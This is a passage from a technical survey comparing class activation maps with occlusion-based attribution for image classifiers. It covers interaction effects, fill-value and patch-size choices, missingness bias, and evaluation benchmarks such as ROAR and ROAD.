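Karjauv measured how often something like this happens in five ready-made ImageNet classifiers, all with a 7 by 7 final grid, average pooling and one linear layer. Karjauv applied the linear layer to each cell separately and took the highest-scoring class as that cell's prediction. A cell counted as background only if it contained no pixel of the bounding boxes that human annotators had drawn around the object. Karjauv then blanked out the boxes and ran the images again. The table gives the share of images in which at least one background cell predicted the correct class.

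| Network | Type | Full image | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolution | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| EfficientNet | Convolution | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| Swin | Attention | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | Convolution and attention | 90.3% | 37.9% |

In an attention layer, each position takes in a weighted mix of the values at other positions, some of them far away. In Swin and MaxViT, about nine images in ten had a background cell that predicted the correct class, but fewer than four in ten did once the object was hidden. Those cells did not overlap the object, so in more than half of these images the evidence probably reached them from the object through earlier layers. Hiding the background made little difference to the cells on the object. In Swin, 75.2% of them predicted the correct class with the background visible and 76.0% with it hidden.

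Karjauv attributes the contrast with ResNet-50 to attention. This is plausible, but another of Karjauv's results suggests that attention is not the whole explanation. When the object was hidden, a ResNet-18, which has no attention layers, fell from 60.8% to 14.9%, nearly as much as a small vision transformer, which fell from 71.9% to 22.1%. Karjauv trained both networks from scratch, so the training recipe may matter too. The measure is also coarse, because a single background cell is enough for an image to count.

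A cell's CAM value is therefore exact for the cell but not for the pixels beneath it in the heatmap. If a map of a dog classifier highlights a patch of lawn beside the dog, the classifier may be using the lawn, or the cell over the lawn may contain evidence that came from the dog. The map looks the same in both cases, but blanking the dog helps to distinguish them. For "basketball", the share of images with a background cell predicting the class stayed between 96% and 98% in Swin and MaxViT after Karjauv hid the ball. The court and the players appear to be enough to predict that class.

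Blanking can also have side effects that push the last term of the formula the other way. In ResNet-50, hiding the object sometimes made the background cells more likely to predict it. The share of images with a background cell that predicted the object rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for the garden spider. In one spider photograph, Karjauv found that cells over the web predicted "spider web", but several switched to "garden spider" when a mask covered the animal. When Karjauv used an image generator to paint the spider out, the web cells again predicted "spider web", but some switched once the same mask was added. Changing the mask's colour did not prevent this. The mask itself therefore seems to have caused the switch in this photograph, perhaps because nearby cells pick up its edge. Karjauv leaves the mechanism open, and a single image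 cannot settle it. An occlusion score can include the network's reaction to the mask as well as the loss of the object.

### The slope on the way to zero

The strip example was linear. Real networks are not, and the gap between slopes and removals has an exact form that Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, derive for a single input feature, such as one pixel value. Write $y$ for the output and $x_i$ for the feature. Then

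$$y(x) - y(x_{i \to 0}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x_i \to \alpha x_i} d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the feature from its original value at $\alpha = 1$ to zero at $\alpha = 0$, while all other features stay fixed. The integral is the average slope along this path, so removing the feature changes the output by the feature's value times that average slope. Gradient times input, a common attribution method, multiplies the same value by the slope at $\alpha = 1$ only. The two are equal when the slope is constant along the path, or when its changes happen to average out.

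The identity accounts for the saturation problem described earlier. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

which a network can compute with one ReLU and a bias. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, and it stays 0 for the first half of the way down to zero. For the second half it is 1, so the average is 0.5, and twice 0.5 is 1, which is how far the output falls. If $x$ measures how much fur is visible, covering half of it costs nothing, and covering all of it costs everything.

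Likewise, if all pixels of a patch fade to zero together, the occlusion score is the sum of each pixel's value times its average slope during the fade. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, nothing can saturate after the last grid, so the saturation that makes CAM differ from occlusion occurs earlier, in the layers that turn pixels into activations. If a cell's activation has levelled off, CAM still counts all of it, even though covering much of the object beneath the cell might barely change it.

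A plain gradient, without the multiplication by the input, measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put in the second investment. But for someone who has invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes more to the total, $105,000 against $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one. CAM and occlusion are both global in this sense, since each describes what the presence of something adds to the score.

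### Features that back each other up

Removing features one at a time also goes wrong when two features can stand in for each other. Let

$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\, a + b)$$

with $a = b = 1$. One could think of $a$ and $b$ as two visible wheels, either of which is enough for "car". Removing $a$ leaves the output at 1, and so does removing $b$. Removing both lowers it to 0. The slopes are 0 as well, because the sum is already past the point where the function flattens. Gradient times input and single-feature occlusion therefore agree perfectly here, and both report that neither wheel matters. Agreement between the two measures is thus not evidence that either has found what the classifier depends on.

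The opposite case is a pair of features that only work together, such as $a$ and $b$ in $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$ at $a = b = 1$. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is 1.

No pair of scores for the two wheels can match every removal, because each score would have to be 0 to match removing one wheel, and the two would have to add up to 1 to match removing both. Ancona and colleagues generalize this into a condition called Sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it for a given $n$ if, for every set of $n$ features, their scores add up to the change in output when all of them are set to zero together. Their theorem covers single-feature occlusion and four gradient-based methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients (which averages the slopes as all features are scaled up together from a blank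 input), DeepLIFT, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. All five satisfy the condition for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case, all five give the same scores.

Gradient times input and occlusion can disagree even when the features act independently. For $f(a) = a^2$, setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by $a^2$, but gradient times input gives $2a^2$. Ancona and colleagues left Grad-CAM out of their comparison because it works only for convolutional networks. However, if the network has average pooling and one linear layer, and the features are the cells of its last grid, CAM satisfies the condition for every $n$ because the cells' effects add up. The condition can fail when the features are pixels.

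### Testing how well single scores predict joint removal

Because no method can pass for every $n$ on a nonlinear network, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes to passing. For each input and value of $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features. For each set, they summed the attributions and recorded how much the output changed when those features were set to zero. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the sums and the output changes, which is 1 when one is an increasing linear function of the other. They used values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of all features and averaged the results over a thousand inputs from each dataset.

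The models ranged from small networks for handwritten digits, with four activation functions, to Inception V3, a large classifier of photographs. Two other models classified film reviews as positive or negative.

Single-feature occlusion has a perfect correlation at $n = 1$ because its scores are the effects of removing each feature alone. In every experiment, this correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew, though on simple models it stayed fairly high up to medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues conclude that occlusion is best at identifying the few most important features, and they recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation for studying the combined effect of many features.

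The effect of removing a set of pixels together includes the effects of pixels acting in pairs and larger groups, which removing pixels one at a time cannot separate. A set of 10 pixels contains 45 pairs and a set of 100 contains 4,950, so joint effects can matter far more in the larger set. When only a few pixels are removed, their individual effects account for most of the change in score.

For an image of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients marked the empty space in the middle of the digit as important, and occlusion did not. Ancona and colleagues then removed pixels one by one in the order each map ranked them. The occlusion ranking changed the output faster up to about 20 pixels, and the integrated-gradients ranking changed it faster after that. They interpret this to mean that no single pixel in the middle mattered much, because the others compensated for its removal, but that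 removing many of them together lowered the score.

The exception was a very shallow network for film reviews, where all the methods gave the same results, with correlations close to the maximum at almost every set size. Each word contributed independently to this network's output, so the linear case of the theorem applied to a trained model. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect, and their maps were noisy.

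Single-pixel scores probably predict the effect of an occluding square less well than this test suggests. The test removed random sets of pixels scattered over the image, while a square removes adjacent pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so they are probably more redundant than scattered ones.

### Which joint effects each method counts

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, work out how fourteen methods, including Grad-CAM and patch occlusion, distribute the joint effects of features. They expand the network's output as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the features, around a blank baseline in which every feature has the fill value. Terms that contain a single feature make up its independent effect. Terms that contain several features make up the interaction of that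 group, which disappears if any feature in the group is set to the fill value. The output is the baseline output plus all independent effects and all interactions.

The interactions can also be computed without derivatives, from the outputs for partly blanked inputs. For two features,

$$J(a,b) = f(a,b) - f(a) - f(b) + f(\text{blank})$$

where $f(a)$ is the output with only $a$ present. For the two wheels this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each wheel has an independent effect of 1, and the interaction of −1 cancels the surplus when both are there. Features that back each other up have negative interactions, and features that need each other have positive ones.

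Deng and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a toy classifier for study rooms,

$$f = 3 \cdot \text{book} + 2 \cdot \text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}$$

where each object is either present (1) or absent (0). With all three in view the output is 5, of which 2 depends on having all three. Removing the book costs 5, and removing the desk or the lamp costs 2. The three occlusion scores add up to 9, because the interaction of 2 has gone in full to each of the three objects. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that splits each interaction equally among its members, gives the book 3⅔ and the others ⅔ each, which adds up to 5.

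Occlusion with patches follows the same rule at the level of patches. Deng and colleagues prove that a patch's score includes the independent effects of all its pixels and, in full, every interaction that involves at least one of them. An interaction inside one patch counts once, and an interaction that spans four patches counts four times, once for each. If the patches cover the image without overlapping, it follows that

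$$\sum_j O_j - \big(f(x) - f(\text{blank})\big) = \sum_S \big(m(S) - 1\big)\, J(S)$$

where $m(S)$ is the number of patches that the group $S$ touches. If the desk and the lamp share a patch and the book has another, the scores are 2 and 5, and they exceed the output by 2. For the two wheels in separate patches, they fall short by 1. A large surplus or deficit in an occlusion map is therefore a sign of strong interactions between patches, though positive and negative ones can cancel.

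Grad-CAM counts no interactions between cells. Deng and colleagues show that, before its final ReLU, Grad-CAM treats the rest of the network as a linear function of the averaged feature maps, and a linear function has no interactions. In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, this part really is linear, so Grad-CAM misses no interactions between cells. The activations already include interactions between pixels from earlier layers. For example, a channel that fires only when book, desk and lamp are all in view carries their whole joint effect, and CAM assigns that effect to the cells where the channel fires. CAM therefore counts the effect once, rather than three times as one-by-one removal would, but it may assign all of it to the desk.

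Deng and colleagues also grade the methods on three principles: a method should account for nearly all the terms of the series, give no credit to features outside a group, and give credit for each effect that adds up to that effect. Patch occlusion meets only the first principle, and Grad-CAM meets only the other two. In their analysis, patch occlusion gives credit to features outside a group because every pixel in a patch receives the patch's whole score. The Shapley value and integrated gradients meet all three principles, but they note that this does not make a method ideal.

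The grading needs care because Deng and colleagues expand the series around the blank baseline for occlusion but around the image itself for gradient times input. An effect that is an interaction in one expansion can be part of a slope in the other. In the study room, gradient times input gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, the same scores as occlusion, even though Deng and colleagues mark it down for leaving out interactions. The scores match because gradient times input leaves out only changes in the slope between the image and the blank, and here each object's slope happens to stay constant as that object fades.

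Their numerical check has a similar limit. In a small network for handwritten digits, first- and second-order terms reproduced the occlusion scores with an error of 2.46% for single pixels and 2.36% for 2 × 2 patches. But the baseline was the image with random noise added, not a blank image. The result supports the formulas but gives little indication of how many orders of interaction matter when a large grey square covers half of an object.

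### Networks that can decide from several combinations

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, offer one way to measure how often real classifiers have backup evidence. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for sets of patches for which, with the rest of the image blurred, the classifier's probability was at least 90% of its value on the full image. Each set had to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it reached that level. In one picture of a harvester, three different small sets each gave a higher probability than the full image did.

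They then deleted patches from each sufficient set one at a time and counted the subsets that still kept at least half of the original probability. The table shows the averages per image for some of the networks.

| Network | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Subsets that keep half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (newer training) | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
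| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, taught by a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if it can decide from any of several small combinations of patches, and compositional if it builds its confidence gradually from many patches. Most convolutional networks, and transformers distilled from one, tend to be disjunctive. They need fewer patches to classify an image confidently, but their confidence drops quickly when one of those patches is removed. Swin-T and DeiT-S need more patches and lose less confidence when a few are removed. ConvNeXt-T needs few patches, like a convolutional network, but thousands of subsets of those patches still keep much of its confidence, as in a transformer.

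Under occlusion, a disjunctive network behaves like the two-wheel example on a larger scale. Covering one patch may break one combination while leaving others whole, and the patch then scores close to zero. A CAM of the same network would still assign importance to every cell that supports the class. The two maps are therefore likely to differ more in such networks, although Jiang and colleagues did not compare them. Their counts also do not measure how independent the alternatives are, because two sufficient sets can share patches. If all of an image's sets contain the dog's nose, covering the nose breaks every set, and its occlusion score will be high.

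Much of the difference between networks came from the type of normalisation, which has little to do with whether a network uses convolution or attention. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately during training, while layer normalisation rescales across channels. When Jiang and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, the number of surviving subsets fell from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters, and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin-T with smaller attention windows. Accuracy did not fall in either case. Narrowing the area that each position could draw on reduced the number of subsets by only about 40%. Jiang and colleagues tentatively suggest that batch normalisation lets a few channels with very large activations dominate the decision.

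These are averages over thousands of images, and Jiang and colleagues point out that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular photograph. So knowing the architecture is not enough to tell whether a near-zero occlusion score means that a patch was irrelevant or that another patch could replace it. Telling the two apart requires covering patches together, and with 49 patches, each image needs 1,176 runs to test every pair and 18,424 to test every triple.

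## How the fill value and the patch size change the occlusion score

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so occlusion has to fill the hidden region with something, usually zero. The colour that zero represents depends on the preprocessing. Suppose a colour channel runs from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 over the training images. Most programs subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation before passing the image to the network, so a black pixel becomes −2 and zero represents mid-grey. Two programs that both set the region to zero may therefore fill it with different colours, one black and the other grey.

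Either square is itself an input, and the training images may have contained nothing like it. Let $y^*$ be the logit that the network would give if it could ignore region $R$ altogether. The occlusion score then splits into two parts:

$$O_R = \big(y^c(x) - y^*\big) + \big(y^* - y^c(x_{R \to v})\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the region, and the second is the network's response to the patch. Occlusion measures only their sum, because a convolutional network cannot compute $y^*$. If the response were the same everywhere, it would shift all scores equally without changing their order. But a black square creates much stronger edges on a bright sky than on a dark coat. If the effects of losing three regions are 3, 1 and 0, and the responses to the square are 0.2, 0.2 and 2, the scores are 3.2, 1.2 and 2, so the third region ranks second even though losing it has no effect.

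Two fills, $u$ and $v$, can be compared without knowing $y^*$. The logit of the original image cancels:

$$O^v_R - O^u_R = y^c(x_{R \to u}) - y^c(x_{R \to v})$$

If both fills are solid colours, neither image on the right contains any of the original region, so the difference between the two maps there depends only on the surrounding pixels and the two colours.

### What black patches do to a classifier

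Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded what a ResNet-50 predicted. With half of each image gone, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. The model classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they removed. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

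Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. They also found it in VGG-16 and Inception V3, and it appeared even when they removed the least salient patches first. These tests removed many patches at once, while a sliding square removes one at a time. A single 16-pixel patch covers about 0.5% of a 224-pixel image, so the model's reaction to the filled patch is probably much smaller. The effect of losing the patch's content is usually small too, so the reaction may not be negligible by comparison.

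### What each fill keeps

| Fill | What remains in the region | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Nothing | Strong edges; a black object hardly changes |
| Mean colour | Average brightness of the dataset | Still a flat square; a grey object hardly changes |
| Noise | Nothing | A texture that photographs rarely contain |
| Blur | Coarse colours and shapes | Evidence leaks through |
| Patch from another image | Realistic but foreign content | May add evidence for or against the class |
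| Shuffled pixels | The region's exact colours | Destroys only their arrangement |
| Inpainting | Plausible content that a generator invents | May restore the object or add artefacts |

Jain and colleagues got much the same results when they replaced black with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. They noticed that a person could still roughly recognise the class of many fully blurred images. Blur thus reduces the bias partly because it removes less information, and a blur-based score mostly measures the loss of fine detail.

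The best fill may also depend on the field. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that solid colours create textures that do not occur in real tissue, and recommends blur or inpainting. Inpainting can also distort the score, because a generator that has learned what usually surrounds a tumour could paint a tumour back into the occluded patch.

The fill also matters when researchers compare attribution methods by removing parts of the image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) evaluated several methods on a detector of AI-generated images. Switching the fill from blur to the mean colour changed the ranking of the methods, even on the same 120 images, so the choice of images was not the cause. With the mean colour, occlusion had an advantage of 0.999, but its 95% interval ran from −0.394 to 3.229, and a control based on the image centre scored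 1.412. Neither fill could reliably separate the methods, so neither ranking is trustworthy.

### Patch size

A small patch often scores close to zero because the rest of the image still contains similar evidence, and noise then makes up more of the score. A large patch removes more of this redundant evidence but also combines the effects of separate regions into one score. Suppose a 64-pixel square covers four 32-pixel quarters, and removing each one alone would change the logit by 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the quarters act independently, the large square scores 0, even though removing each quarter alone changes the logit.

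Large patches also blur location. If all the evidence sits at one point, every square $p$ pixels wide that covers the point gets the full score. If the map assigns each score to the centre of its square, it shows a plateau $p$ pixels wide. If it instead gives each pixel the average score of all the squares covering it, it shows a peak that slopes away over $p$ pixels on each side. With the 35-pixel square that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the plateau is about as wide as one cell of a 7 by 7 CAM.

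Jain and colleagues found missingness bias at every patch width they tried, from 14 to 56 pixels, though it was weaker for very large patches. They also found it with superpixels, irregular segments that follow the edges in an image.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared the effects of these choices with the effect of the formula that turns the network's outputs into scores. They started from RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting class scores. Their quality measure changed significantly with how they divided the image and whether they scored whole segments or single pixels, but changed little with the formula.

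### The flood-detection benchmark

In the most detailed comparison of fills and patch sizes, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) trained a network to mark flooded areas in satellite radar images. They used about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels, covering eleven floods. The two classes were water and background. Water usually returns little of the radar signal and looks dark, so a dark fill can resemble water.

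Schlegel and Hänsch scored a patch by how far covering it lowered the average probability of water over the area that the network had marked as water, excluding the pixels under the patch. They used this average because the network labels every pixel and so gives no single class score. They tried squares of 8, 32 and 128 pixels, with and without overlap, and superpixels of matching size. They filled the patch with the darkest value in the channel, the mean of the background pixels, a random value typical of the neighbourhood, a patch from another image, or a random shuffle of the patch's own pixels.

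Smaller patches gave smaller scores, while 128-pixel squares gave coarse maps in which one score could cover a river and both its banks. Superpixels followed the image structures best.

The fill value could change the sign of the occlusion score. The table shows typical scores for one group of images in which water, mainly wide rivers, covered a large area. A positive score means that covering the region lowered the probability of water elsewhere.

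| Fill | Water regions | Background regions |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest value | Positive | Positive, generally higher |
| Background mean | Positive | Negative |
| Shuffled pixels | Negative | Positive |

Filling with random neighbourhood values or patches from other images gave broadly the same results as filling with the background mean, probably because most of the dataset is background. From the background-mean map, a reader would conclude that the network finds floods by looking at water and that the land distracts it. Shuffling the pixels leads to the opposite conclusion for the same images.

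Each map correctly shows how the output changed. Pasting the darkest value onto land in effect adds false water, and shuffling mostly breaks up the shoreline, which is why its scores peaked there. The fills therefore test different changes to the scene, and none of them simply removes a region.

Schlegel and Hänsch then removed regions in the order each map ranked them and measured how well the predicted water still overlapped the reference labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They first filled the removed regions with random noise, but the network labelled the noise as water, so they instead replaced water with the background mean and background with the water mean. In the river scenes, removing the top 30% of regions ranked by the background-mean maps cut the overlap to about 0.3. With the ranking from the darkest-value maps, the overlap stayed fairly stable until about 70% of the regions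 were removed.

This result favours the background mean, but the test erased water with the same fill that produced those maps. Schlegel and Hänsch do not name a generally best fill. They also give no single coefficient for the disagreement between maps, so the benchmark does not show how much more the fill matters than the patch size. It covers only one network and a two-class task. Few fills for photographs would imitate a class so directly, although black patches come close for "crossword puzzle".

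### When removing pixels improved the result

An older experiment produced an even odder effect. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) ranked inputs by the gradient of the loss (the training error for the correct label), treating those with negative gradients as most important and those with positive gradients as least important. They then replaced the lowest-ranked inputs with the dataset's mean.

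Removing pixels sometimes improved performance. On ten classes of handwritten digits, removing the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels raised accuracy from 99.03% to 99.6%. A detector of singing voices also improved at some levels of removal. With only the digits 0 and 1, accuracy was still 99.5% after 782 of the 784 pixels were replaced with the mean. Filling with the image's minimum instead lowered accuracy to 78.7%. Filling with its maximum reversed the general pattern, so that removing the lowest-ranked pixels reduced accuracy.

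Subramanian and colleagues suggest that keeping the edges of the digit matters most. A linear approximation explains the reversal more simply. Changing a pixel from $x_i$ to $v$ changes the loss by about $g_i(v - x_i)$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel. Filling with the minimum can only lower a pixel, so it reduces the loss wherever the gradient is positive, while filling with the maximum increases it there. The ranking also uses the correct label, so the choice of pixels carries information about the answer. The improvement does not show that the removed pixels had been misleading the classifier in ordinary use.

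### Retraining after removal

If the trouble comes from patches the network did not see in training, one response is to train on images that contain them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a test of attribution methods. ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by a method's scores, replaces the top share with the mean colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in the new networks' accuracy.

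Hooker and colleagues first removed pixels at random. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% with 90% of the pixels removed, but networks that they retrained on images with as many pixels removed reached 63.53%. The altered images evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

They also built a small dataset with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed in that order, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features (75%) had been removed. On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better under ROAR than a random ranking.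 Two methods that combine the squares or the variance of 15 noisy estimates did much better. The experiment did not include CAM or occlusion.

The main objection is that the retrained network is not the one the user wanted to explain. It may rely on pixels that the original ignored, in which case a correct explanation of the original will score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes, and also that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant evidence has been removed. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

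Vision transformers can avoid the need for retraining. They cut the image into patches and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that the attention layers process as a set. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the missing region. As more patches were removed, their transformer kept its original predictions far longer than the ResNet-50, and training it with half of the patches missing hardly changed its behaviour. Dropping tokens is about as close as anyone has come to computing $y^*$, but the method doesn't work for convolutional networks because they don't use tokens.

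### Making the removal harder to see

A subtler flaw in ROAR is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) noted in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object, ROAR removes it, and the retrained network infers the side from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good method a poor score.

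To test how much masks reveal about the class, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. A sliding square does not reveal the class in this way because its positions are the same for every image.

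Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the gap so that it is hard to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the program sets the missing pixel to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the exact averages.

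Rong and colleagues checked whether ROAD ranks eight attribution methods consistently. A good ranking should be the same whether one removes the most or the least important pixels first. The table gives the rank correlations between the orderings of the methods.

| Comparison | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
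| Most important first vs least important first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retraining vs none, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining vs none, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining changed little once the fill was less obvious, so ROAD skips it. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. Krebs and colleagues later used ROAD in their prostate study.

ROAD faces a different objection, that a fill can be hard to detect without being neutral. It works well for scattered pixels because adjacent pixels are very similar, with a correlation of 0.89 in CIFAR-10. Inside a 32-pixel square, the nearest known pixels may be 16 pixels away, so its formula produces a smooth, slightly noisy patch with no texture, and a network could probably still react to that. Rong and colleagues also report that some inconsistencies remain, and agreement between two versions of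 a test does not prove that either gives the right order.

### Correcting the output instead

More recent work tries to avoid changing either the network or the fill value. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, start with a brain-scan classifier that correctly predicted "tumour" but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible.

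One measure of the bias is how far masking shifts the frequencies of the predicted classes. If $p_k$ is the share of intact images that the network assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of masked images that it assigns to that class, the bias is $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$. For a shift from an even split between "healthy" and "tumour" to 90% "healthy", it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The measure misses changes that cancel out, so it would be zero if masking switched equal numbers of predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour".

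MCal, the correction by Sridhar and colleagues, multiplies the logit vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They fit both so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the model's prediction for the intact image. Fitting takes little compute, and the problem is convex, so gradient descent will not get stuck in a poor local solution. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the image that is missing, because the bias depends strongly on that fraction.

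Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often matched or beat remedies that need more computation. Retraining did better than MCal on the brain scans, and filling with the mean gave inconsistent results.

The method is trained to treat the intact image's class as correct even when the masked area contained the decisive evidence, so the correction could hide some of the effect that occlusion is supposed to measure. It also applies the same matrix wherever the patch is, so it can only partly correct a reaction that varies with the patch's position.

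Another option is to edit the image content instead of covering it. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler use an image-editing model to darken a dog's fur step by step as they record a classifier's output. The edited pictures look far more natural than a dog with a grey square on it. But the result describes a property, such as fur colour, and gives no region score to compare with a CAM.

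### How far two occlusion maps can differ

Jain and colleagues made the most direct test of the fill's effect on a map. They used LIME to blank 1,000 random sets of patches per image and fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the patches still present. They ran it on each image with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of top-ranked patches by dividing the number of patches in both lists by the number in either. Averaged over 10,000 photographs, the ResNet-50's lists agreed little more than random ones.

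That is close to the worst case, since LIME blanks many patches at once and the fill colours were extreme. Two maps made with a single sliding square, one filled with grey and the other with a blurred copy of the image, should agree better. Still, in the radar images, changing the fill reversed the signs of whole regions even though only one patch was occluded at a time.

Disagreement of this kind puts a ceiling on any agreement with CAM, because CAM gives one map per image and class, whatever the fill. If two occlusion maps have a rank correlation of $r$ with each other, the average of CAM's correlations with the two cannot exceed

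$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

A rank correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of ranks, after subtracting the mean rank from each. If two occlusion maps of the same image have a rank correlation of $r$, a third map agrees best with both when its ranks lie halfway between theirs. The highest correlation it can have with both is 0.95 for $r = 0.8$, 0.71 for $r = 0$, and 0.5 for $r = -0.5$. A correlation of 0.6 between CAM and a grey-square map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the grey-square map agrees with a black-square or blurred map of the same image.

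## Tests on networks whose decisive regions are known

CAM may give the lawn beside a dog a high score while occlusion gives it almost none. Evidence from the dog could have spread to the lawn's location inside the network, or the network could use the lawn but get enough evidence from the dog when the lawn is covered. On an ordinary network, the two maps alone cannot show which explanation is right.

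Grading the maps by removing pixels raises the problem of fill values again, and a meaningless map can easily get a good grade on some of these measures. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) includes a deliberately meaningless map, with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two. Average drop, a common grade, multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class score falls. On 1,000 photographs, the meaningless map scored about as well as real ones on this measure, probably because multiplying by 0.5 only dims the picture. ROAD did distinguish it from real maps. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, an occlusion-based grade was near zero and too noisy to separate the methods.

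Several groups have built networks whose decisive regions are partly known in advance. In some, certain image regions cannot affect the score. In others, they trained the network to rely on one small region.

### Four images with separate classifiers

An older test, the Grid Pointing Game, puts four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and asks for a map of one class. Its localisation score is the share of the positive credit that lands on the right photograph:

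$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution inside the tile}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its credit evenly scores 0.25. This score can be misleading because the network still receives the whole grid. In one grid, the top-left and bottom-right tiles showed two kinds of dog, and occlusion correctly credited both because the second dog affected the first dog's logit.

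*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removes this ambiguity with a test called DiFull, for "fully disconnected". The test passes each tile through the convolutional layers separately and gives each tile its own classification head, the last part of the network, which computes class scores from feature maps. Pixels outside a tile cannot affect that tile's score, so any credit an attribution method gives them for that score is a mistake.

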